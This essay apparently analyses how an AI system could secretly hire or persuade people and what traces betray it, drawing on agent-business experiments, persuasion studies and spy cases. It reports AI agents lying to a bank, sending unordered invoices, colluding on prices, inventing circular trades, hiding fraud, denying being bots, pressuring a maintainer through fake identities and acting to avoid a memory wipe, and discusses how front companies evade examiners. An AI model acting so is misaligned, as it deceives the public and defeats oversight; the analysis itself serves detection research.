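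Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer think courts would reject Bayern's reading. They argue that the law lets a company go without members for a time so that it can survive the loss of its last owner, and that a judge would not read this as permission for software to run one for ever. No court seems to have ruled on this. Other kinds of company are less flexible, since a Delaware corporation and a British company each need at least one human director.

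The dispute may not matter much to a covert employer. A company with no members would stand out because it would have nobody to name on any form, and a company whose owner never checks what it does would work just as well. That owner could be one of the human allies Karnofsky imagines, or an investor who believes she has backed an ordinary start-up.

### Where a human still has to sign

A US company needs a number from the tax authority to hire staff, and the application must name a responsible individual. US rules also require banks to identify at least one person with significant responsibility for running a company, even if nobody owns a quarter of it. Krook points out that an agent that hires through a marketplace needs a card or login details from its user.

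Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI systems in charge of real businesses, has run into these requirements repeatedly. It opened a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the start-up signed the three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* lists signing contracts among the things it still cannot do.

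At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona had more trouble. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that many suppliers asked for BankID, a Swedish digital identity that an AI system cannot have. Mona took a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall instead of looking for the cheapest one, apparently because Vattenfall didn't ask for BankID. The requirement made the café more expensive to run but didn't keep it from opening.

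Banks were harder to get past in a simulated test by the evaluation company Vals AI. In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six AI assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the deadline had passed. Vals AI intercepted their messages and used simulated recipients to reply. The assistants sent the passenger's bank 152 messages, but it never opened a dispute, according to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*. Much of the correspondence was about identity checks that only the passenger could complete. To explain her absence, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that she was abroad, and later that she was somewhere remote. Vals AI tested each model only once, and a real bank clerk might have been more patient or less.

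The person who signs is a witness, like the hired courier, and could be a much better one, because she knows who asked her to sign and may be able to read the agents' instructions and message logs. But she might never look at them, and a nominee knows even less. An AI-run firm also has few other insiders. If it has one signatory and three couriers, four people could call the police, and the couriers see only their own deliveries.

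### How well agents run real businesses

Anthropic and Andon Labs began with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, a version of Claude, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on a newer model and had better tools and a checklist to follow before it quoted a price. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to three cities.

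People still did a lot of the work, including stocking the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. Claudius also had poor judgement about the law. It and its AI manager were ready to agree a price for onions months ahead, which a US law of 1958 forbids, until an employee stopped them. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. A covert employer that made mistakes like these would soon come to the attention of labour inspectors.

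When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over a similar machine, one of them showed Claudius a document that purported to prove the business existed to bring the newsroom joy. Claudius ordered a live fish, and profits collapsed, according to the newsletter Blockworks.

Later tests gave agents more freedom. In August 2026, seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too much, it used the payment firm Stripe to send strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices after recipients complained. An agent working for a hidden controller would probably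 also have been noticed through complaints.

Qwen also persuaded a programmer to recommend its service publicly in return for a free check of his code. This is a very mild form of bought influence, and no money changed hands. When a firm trades useful goods or services for influence, bank records won't show it.

The most recent results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026. Each business began with $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money.

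| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little. One of its businesses sold nothing and had the smallest loss, $18, while a funeral-programme printing business run by Claude made two sales and lost $503. These losses exclude the cost of running the models. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the test is weak evidence of how these businesses would have done after a year.

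A front company doesn't have to be profitable. A controller with savings could cover a loss of $200 every few days, and a loss-making start-up wouldn't look suspicious. Profits matter more to a plan that needs thousands of workers or has no other source of money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems that can earn and spend money on their own would be a new kind of AI, and that governments should prepare for them now. The real businesses tested so far don't support themselves without human help.

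### What agents do when a simulated firm is failing

Simulated businesses can run for much longer, but their markets are invented. *CEO-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a fictional software company with $1 million to run for 500 simulated days. Only three models finished with more money than they started with, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, and a simple set of fixed rules without any AI beat nearly all the models.

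Failure matters here because a failing firm may turn to crime. Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) studied this in three stages in *Claude Coke*, a position paper from ETH Zurich for the NeurIPS conference. They first had agents run small businesses that traded with one another along a supply chain, and many went bankrupt. They then looked at which tools an agent under financial pressure used to recover its losses, with dark-web activity among the options. Finally, they tested whether agents operating a browser would complete a purchase at a simulated checkout when the page gave little sign that the deal was illegal.

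The financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose and how often, and the agents often used harmful means to relieve it. Hollbeck and colleagues ran the experiments with the models available when they submitted the paper, then repeated them in December 2026 with 16 newer ones. Two of these were "abliterated", meaning someone had removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Their results show what a controller could get from a modified open model rather than how a standard product behaves.

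The results are better evidence that unsupervised agents may commit crimes than of how often they would. The experimenters supplied the illegal options, whereas a real agent would have to find a seller and get the money to him. These firms also weren't secretly recruiting people. Still, the general finding is bad news for the clean front company, because any illegal purchase or sale by its agents creates a transaction that investigators can find. A bankruptcy also brings in creditors and often a liquidator, who will go through the books.

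Other simulated businesses cheated while they were doing well. In a version of Vending-Bench where models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements and finished with a record average balance of $11,182, according to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*. Its rivals spent half the simulation complaining to a management that never replied, whereas real competitors could complain to a regulator.

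Agents can also make a company's books less reliable. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation from Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, has six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which companies sell to each other to inflate their revenue or profit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part, so whether the trades went ahead depended on which agent was on the other side. In *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026), most of the 16 models tested suppressed evidence of fraud to protect a simulated company's profits. An auditor of an AI-run firm would therefore want records from its bank and customers as well as those its agents prepared.

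None of this shows that agents would behave the same way with real money. Andon Labs' slides from the AI Engineer conference (2026) include a case in which Claude Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason not to pay.

### False names on real payrolls

North Korea has put hidden workers on the payrolls of companies that did nothing wrong. Thousands of its IT specialists take remote jobs abroad under false identities and pass most of their wages to the state. UN experts have estimated the income at $250 million to $600 million a year. Here the workers deceive the employer about whom it is paying, rather than an AI employer deceiving its workers, but the payments are equally ordinary.

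Christina Chapman of Arizona helped such workers get jobs at 309 US companies using the stolen identities of 68 Americans. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. Somebody approached her online in 2020 and asked her to be the "US face" of a business. Employers sent laptops to her home, where she kept them running so the workers could log in from abroad and appear to be in the United States. She also received the workers' pay there and passed money on. The FBI found more than 90 laptops when it searched the house in October 2023, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

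The identity checks failed because the identities were real. KnowBe4, a computer security training company, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a clean background check. Its security software detected malware loading on his new laptop, and the company cut off his access within about half an hour. Amazon caught another worker because his keystrokes took slightly too long to reach the computer he was supposedly sitting at.

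In both cases, the employer noticed a computer behaving oddly, and the wage payments had raised no alarm. Payroll records later helped prosecutors work out how many companies had paid and how much. A worker who typed from the right country and installed no malware might have kept his job, and we can't tell from the known cases how many did.

The operation was physically exposed at Chapman's house, because the company laptops had to be kept somewhere. In June 2025 US authorities announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. An AI system that took remote jobs to earn money would need similar hosts whenever an employer sent it a computer. However, false identities are probably getting cheaper. A threat report by Anthropic (2025) describes criminals using AI at every stage of fraud, including to create false identities.

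### What an examiner can still test

A ledger doesn't record the purpose of a payment, but an examiner can check, for example, whether the spending fits the business. If the translation company paid for 400 deliveries last month and its customers ordered 380, she can ask about the other 20. The agents could avoid this by having a second company order those 20 deliveries, but she could then examine that company, which would have its own bank account and signatory.

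Odd spending is weak evidence of a plot as long as honest agents also spend oddly. Luna stocked its shop mainly with candles, which Vedomosti attributes to the agent's unexplained liking for them rather than to demand. An inspector who treated every strange purchase as a sign of a plot would have the same false-alarm problem as a bank. It would be better to look for spending that is odd in a consistent direction, such as repeated visits to one site when no customer has asked for them.

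She can also ask who benefits. If a company makes real profits but its official owner receives nothing and doesn't mind, somebody else may be in control. Start-up owners may also receive nothing because the company reinvests all its profits, so this test becomes more informative after several years, which may be too late.

The most promising test is who gives the instructions, and an AI-run firm could be easier to examine on this point than a human-run one. An agent's operator can record its messages, its actions and the reasoning it writes out before it acts, while a human manager can keep his reasons to himself. Bottleneck Labs published such logs for all seven of its agents, and they contain reasoning that a bank statement would not show. For example, Qwen's logs include reasoning about whether uninvited invoices are too aggressive, followed by the conclusion that they are "a legitimate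 sales action".

But the operator can delete the logs, and a capable agent might not write down its real reasons. An examiner could try questioning the agent. Cass, an agent the mathematician Hannah Fry helped build, gave its passwords to a stranger who claimed that its memory was about to be wiped, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). Agents this easy to trick would be bad at keeping a conspiracy secret, but their answers are also unreliable. Luna, for example, told NBC News about products it had never ordered and later admitted to inventing details in interviews.

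All these tests assume that the examiner can recognise a suspicious pattern. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find tricks that no human understands and so nobody would notice. Matching deliveries with orders would help against such a system only where its plan still depended on people doing visible things.

### Whether an agent has to identify itself

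Several companies want agents to carry proof of who sent them. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user digitally signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, lets an agent sign its requests so that a shop can tell it from other bots. If these systems spread, an investigator could trace a purchase from the agent to the customer who authorised it.

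In late 2026 such schemes are still voluntary. They can show that a particular agent has permission to act for a particular customer, but they can't show that a visitor without a signature is human. An agent that operates a browser with a person's password looks like that person. It could also use x402, a protocol from the exchange Coinbase that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins without opening an account. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, warn that such access creates new ways for AI to cause harm, and they call for technical research to prevent it.

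The law mostly regulates what people are told. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required developers to design systems that let people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It might cover an agent that hires a worker, if a court counts that as a commercial transaction, but it wouldn't cover one that persuades someone to deliver a package as a favour.

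Honest agents don't always volunteer that they are AIs either. Luna interviewed about 20 applicants for its shop and told one it was an AI when she asked why its camera was off. Vedomosti reports that many of the others still believed at the end that they had spoken to a person.

A controller that wants to stay hidden can break these rules. Once the authorities know about the agent, the rules give them something to punish and a reason to shut an account. To bind an unwilling agent, banks and platforms would have to refuse everyone who couldn't prove that a human or a registered agent was acting. That would burden ordinary customers, and it still wouldn't stop the human allies Karnofsky describes.

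For now, some AI models refuse to take certain steps in running a business. In Andon Labs' test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, but Claude Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity", and GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Faisal counts 21 requests for human help from Astra. Each request brings in a person who could ask what the business is for, but whoever controls the business can choose a model that doesn't make such requests.

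## Finding persuasion when no money changes hands

A front company has to pay its couriers, and their wages leave bank records. An AI system that persuaded people to make deliveries for free would leave no payment records, but persuasion often leaves a fuller record than a payment does, because many conversations now happen in writing. It can still be hard to detect, because banks have to check their records for signs of crime, while most conversations are read only by the people in them.

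### What a conversation leaves behind

Suppose an agent writes to a woman and persuades her to deliver a package as a favour. She has the messages on her phone and remembers at least some of them. The email or messaging service may have a copy. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the model's provider has received the whole exchange and the agent's instructions. If the agent approached her on a public forum, anyone can read what it wrote there.

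The persuader also has to buy things. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026). Workers in these compounds befriend strangers online and then talk them into fake investments. They often set up false profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. A campaign may also pay for phone numbers, web hosting and access to a model. These payments don't identify the people it persuades, but investigators could use them to trace a suspicious account to whoever paid for it.

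Unlike a bank entry, a transcript can also show purpose. A $25 payment looks the same whether the package contains a cold drink or a weapon, but the messages may reveal what the sender wanted. The operator's own chats can reveal even more. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which revealed some of their thinking about how to stay hidden.

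The target's copy of the messages is often less revealing. Workers in the scam compounds spend weeks asking their targets about lunch, sleep and hopes for the future, and an outsider who read those messages would find little wrong with them.

Sometimes there is no usable record, and an investigator may have only the target's memory. A phone company normally records that a call took place but not what anyone said. Some apps encrypt messages so that the service can't read them, or delete them automatically. The scam workers moved promising targets to encrypted apps early on. OpenAI's policy has been to erase a chat within about 30 days after the user deletes it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons, whereas US banks generally have to keep their records for five years. If a controller runs an open model on his own computers, no provider holds the logs and he can wipe them himself.

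Criminals don't always take that precaution. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. They also described strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. The people in charge had evidently considered who might read the logs but still chose a commercial provider.

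### Four months on Reddit

Persuasion can go unnoticed for months even when the complete record of it is public. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to comments that succeed.

The researchers compared three kinds of comment. The first was generic. The second was tailored to the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits, as guessed by another model from earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in all, some under invented identities such as a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

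In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their AI-written comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had raised concerns that an AI had written them. Reddit had removed some of the accounts, but apparently nobody there realised they were part of an experiment. The experiment became public because the researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, who told users the next month. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the figures never went through peer review.

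Some users may have had suspicions they kept to themselves, but the forum was full of people who enjoy picking arguments apart, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Tracing was trivial once the researchers confessed, because they gave the moderators a list of accounts, which a covert controller would not do. Anyone could then look up the comments that remained.

### How often people notice

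Reddit's users volunteered no suspicions, but nobody had asked them for any. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked their participants directly in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot, after picking a fifth of the books at random to promote. Participants then said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The last column of the table shows what share of the books they named were promoted, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

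| How the books were promoted | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them and concealed this | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

When the chatbot concealed its intent, 14.6% of participants said they had noticed bias. The figure for the search page works out at about 12%, so a shop that only counted complaints could hardly tell a covertly persuasive chatbot from an ordinary page of search results. Checking which books customers complained about would work better, because participants who noticed the covert chatbot's bias usually named the right books, while those who reported bias on the search page mostly named the wrong ones.

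The labels helped people notice the promotion but did little to stop it from working. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found something similar with money at stake. Participants chose between two index funds. One paid more whatever the market did, but participants had to do some arithmetic with two different fees to see which. Without advice, 64% picked the better fund, compared with 34% of those advised by a chatbot secretly instructed to promote the worse one.

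Another group knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. In this group 35% picked the better fund, so the disclosure made practically no difference. But they didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, so they couldn't tell whether to discount the advice. A warning that named the fund might have worked better.

In about nine out of ten chats, the chatbots argued from the funds' fees, as an honest adviser would. A regulator who read one transcript might see nothing wrong, because the instruction to favour one fund was in a prompt that customers never saw. Greubel and colleagues suggest screening for recommendations of a product that is strictly worse than an available equivalent. This should work for index funds, where there is a right answer, but there is no right answer to whether someone should deliver a package for a new friend.

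People are also poor at noticing when a persuader's facts are wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run for Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. How strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers didn't tell participants what they were talking to or ask them to guess, so the experiments don't show how many recognised the AI.

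### A week with a false friend

Gressel and colleagues tested whether people would recognize an AI that posed as a human for a week. They told 22 volunteers to expect to get to know two people on WhatsApp. One partner was a university staff member, and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent sent short messages with small typos, waited before replying, and went offline at night.

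The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human (p = 0.007 on a combined score). On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four).

With so few volunteers, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The requests also differed, since the agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. The human partners were not professional scammers and had only six hours of training. But the agent did keep up the pretence. Some volunteers had moments of doubt, and one asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his replies. The agent replied that it was typing between work projects, and she believed it.

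Once they knew that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. There had evidently been clues, such as the agent forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but people explained them away until they learned that an AI had been involved.

Asking directly did not help. Gressel and colleagues gave three leading models the agent's instructions and asked each one five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. The models denied being bots every time. All three are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

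### The price of staying hidden

An AI persuader has to give up some of its advantage to pass for a human. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems shifted people's views on political issues 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. But the AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Replies that long and fast would soon have raised doubts in anyone who thought they were chatting with a person.

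When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot was also less persuasive when it had to conceal its intent, which reduced the share of people who chose a promoted book by a third.

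A controller might not mind, because an agent that matches a champion debater and can hold thousands of conversations at once is still formidable. The agent could also admit to being an AI and hide only its purpose. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a long, instant answer from one would not seem unusual.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A persuader who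 needs lasting support probably has to stay in touch, and each further conversation can leave more evidence, but one who needs only a single errand done may need just an afternoon of messages.

### Why few people complain

People who have been misled are often content, and someone who has changed her mind usually regards the new opinion as her own. In the fund experiment, investors rated the chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 when it pushed the worse fund and 4.08 when it pushed the better one. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, the share of participants who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about five percentage points.

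Other people realise what happened but are ashamed, as victims of romance scams often are. Someone who did a favour has usually lost nothing, so she has no refund to claim. She may also not know whom to tell. Persuading people is normally legal, even for bad reasons, so she may have no crime to report to the police.

The number of people approached therefore matters a lot. Suppose 15% of them notice something odd, and one in a hundred of those tells somebody who looks into it. If n is the number of people approached and they act independently,

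chance of at least one useful report = 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^n

The chance of exposure is 78% with 1,000 people and 3% with 20. A recruiter who wanted 20 helpers and persuaded one person in ten would have to approach 200, which raises the chance to 26%. The inputs are guesses, but a campaign to sway the public is clearly much more likely to be exposed than an attempt to recruit a few people.

### How investigators find campaigns

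Software that scans messages for signs of harm is bad at detecting friendly manipulation. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used filters on 250 simulated romance-scam conversations. Each conversation covered seven days of the friendly early stages, before the scammer pushes the target to invest. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which were full of threats and urgency, but only 2% of the romance scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers counted no correct detections.

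This is a harsh test, since two of the filters are designed to detect abusive language rather than fraud. All three also assessed one message at a time, and an AI model had written the conversations. A company that can examine whole accounts has much more evidence to work with.

Security teams at AI firms and social networks look mainly for connections between accounts, such as logging in from the same address, passing on the same links, or posting at the same moments. Meta removes networks from Facebook and Instagram for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. The rule applies whatever the accounts post, even if it is all true.

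OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Russian and hid their location with VPNs. The users had asked ChatGPT to remove any hint that they were Russian. Most of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose index of national sovereignty flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere.

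One of the users had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and kept asking for Russian-language summaries of those channels, which connected them to the same operation. Readers of the posts could not have seen any of this. A social network could have noticed the shared links, but only the AI provider had the prompts.

The wording also helped, more because it could be matched across accounts than because of what it argued. In another case, Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that investigators matched a batch of comments from one ChatGPT account to posts by six accounts on X. Similar content can also mislead. When an X account in one operation posted images that a known Chinese network had already shared, OpenAI said the overlap was not enough to prove a link.

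Language mistakes are another clue, but they may not remain useful. An article on the Burke website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI thinks this was a bad machine translation, and says its models didn't write the website's articles. A current model is unlikely to make that mistake. A clue used in hacking investigations has already weakened, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A sophisticated attack used to suggest a well-funded state group, but Anthropic no longer considers that a reliable sign, because lone operators can now run attacks that recently required a skilled team.

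In the Burke case, OpenAI says the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but it names nobody. It also could not establish how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences. The website was a year and a half old when OpenAI published its findings in August 2026. Most of the posts had few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

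According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), such campaigns are seldom limited to one platform, so each firm usually sees only part of the activity. Someone who ran an open model privately would never appear in an AI provider's report, although a social network might still catch their accounts.

AI firms can also overlook what is in their own logs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that messages between AI agents at OpenAI had been logged but at first went unnoticed.

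### Pressure on a software maintainer

Sometimes the target stops the attempt. In a case that AISI described in August 2026, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program, but the maintainer refused. Someone who refuses can keep the messages and warn others, which someone who is persuaded has no reason to do. False identities can make one controller look like many people, but each adds an account that investigators might connect to the rest.

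The same approach has worked for people. In 2021 someone calling himself Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that is part of most Linux systems. The next year, other accounts, probably fake, complained to the overworked maintainer about slow progress and urged him to share control, which he eventually did. In early 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door.

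The emails pressuring the maintainer had been on a public mailing list for almost two years, where anyone could read them. A Microsoft engineer discovered the back door because logins on his computer were taking half a second too long. People then quickly found the old emails and understood their purpose. But nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and there is no known payment to the maintainer that investigators could have traced.

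### Who has to report manipulation

Banks must report suspicious payments, but few laws require anyone to report suspected manipulation. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but as Greubel and colleagues point out, the ban applies only under demanding conditions, including impaired decision-making and significant harm. The Act also says people must know when they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't require anyone to tell them whose interests the AI serves.

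Some reporting duties come close to covering persuasion without payment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services such as social networks must tell the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The largest platforms must also assess every year how people could manipulate their services, for instance with fake accounts. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but these involve outcomes such as death, major damage or a breach of fundamental rights. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. That law covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't cover a model that only deceives a stranger into running an errand.

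In the US, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which prosecutors used in the Tenet case, can apply even when no one is paid, because acting at a foreign principal's request is enough. But the proxy is the one who must register, and she can't do that if she doesn't know whom she is working for. An AI system acting for itself also might not count as a foreign principal.

A general duty to report manipulation would produce many false alarms. In the test by Gressel and colleagues, OpenAI's filter caught no romance scams but flagged one of the 250 ordinary chats. At that rate, a provider with 100 million conversations a day would have 400,000 false alarms. The duty would also require companies to search private conversations for something that is usually legal. A narrower duty to report networks of false accounts would avoid much of this, since security teams already look for them, but it would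 miss an agent that recruits a few people from a single account.

For now, AI firms mostly decide for themselves what to look for and whom to tell. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate".

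## Comparing the two routes on the same cases

Covert payment and covert persuasion are hard to compare directly because the evidence comes from different places, mostly banks and prosecutors for payment and experiments and social networks for persuasion. Espionage comes closest to a fair comparison because intelligence services have recruited the same kind of official by both methods, and the same investigators have had to find them. Official reports and court papers on four Americans offer a rough check on John William Davis's judgement that spies who believe in the cause are the hardest to catch.

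### The deposits of Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames worked on Soviet counterintelligence at the CIA. In April 1985, when he was in debt, he left a letter at the Soviet embassy in Washington offering information for $50,000. The KGB paid him in cash a month later. He kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. By then he had received about $2.5 million, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994).

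In the first year Ames collected the money over lunch with a Soviet diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin. The CIA had approved these meetings because it thought Ames was assessing Chuvakhin as a possible source. Ames usually came away with $20,000 to $50,000 and split it into deposits of less than $10,000, so that his banks wouldn't have to report them. But he sometimes deposited more at once, and the Treasury's database had records of cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986.

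Nobody at the CIA asked for these entries until a colleague of Ames raised the alarm in November 1989. The colleague knew that Ames had had little money before a posting to Rome, that he now owned an expensive house, and that his wife's family wasn't rich. An investigator found that the house had cost $540,000, though Ames earned less than $70,000 a year, and found no sign of a mortgage.

The inquiry then stalled. The investigator went on a two-month training course, nobody took over his work, and his superiors gave him other leads when he returned. The CIA's security office later checked Ames's account at one credit union but no other institution, because its officials didn't know they had the legal power to ask. Ames passed a lie-detector test in April 1991. That summer an officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well connected and financially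 stable. This seemed to explain the money, and the CIA put the inquiry on hold.

In spring 1992 a joint CIA and FBI team asked banks and card companies for Ames's records. Replies began arriving in June, and from August the team matched many of the deposits to his meetings with Chuvakhin. These matches came more than seven years after the first payment and almost three years after the colleague's warning, but only a few months after the team asked for the records.

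Investigators had neglected both Ames's deposits and his meetings, and they needed both to identify him. Until the team compared the two, his wealth could have come from his in-laws, or even from smuggling drugs or emeralds. The FBI's Washington office had records of many meetings that Ames had never reported, and the FBI had asked the CIA two or three times why it wasn't getting his reports. An unpaid spy would also have had to meet somebody.

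Spending beyond one's salary had also cast suspicion on an innocent person. In 1988 the same investigator looked into another CIA employee who knew about some of the betrayed operations and was living far beyond a CIA salary. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. A bank would consider one false alarm very few, but this one took a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to the case.

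Even a prompt inquiry would have come too late for some of Ames's victims. Within a month of the first payment, he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counts ten people whom the Soviet Union executed. In *Aldrich Ames and Me*, Colin Thompson, a former CIA officer who knew Ames, puts the deaths at about 15 (Thompson, 2026). But Ames kept betraying sources for years, and an investigator who read the bank records in 1986 might have prevented much of that.

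### Robert Hanssen's savings account

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. He received at least $21,000 in the first, at least $500,000 and three diamonds in the second, and $50,000 in the third, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). The FBI found another $50,000 waiting for him shortly before his arrest. He put much of the KGB's money into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

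In 25 years the FBI never asked Hanssen for a detailed statement of his finances. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 of unexplained cash in a drawer. The brother-in-law told a supervisor, who dismissed the concern. Hanssen later told the inspector general's team that a serious disclosure requirement would have deterred him more than any other security measure.

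The FBI identified Hanssen from information it received late in 2000, not by tracing money. For years before that, it was convinced that the spy it was looking for was a CIA officer, whom it later exonerated. The journalist David Wise reported that the FBI had paid a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for a file on the case.

The FBI also overlooked a clue that an unpaid spy could have left. Hanssen repeatedly searched its computer system for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could keep an audit trail, but the FBI didn't review these records unless someone had already made an allegation.

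### Two believers who worked for Cuba

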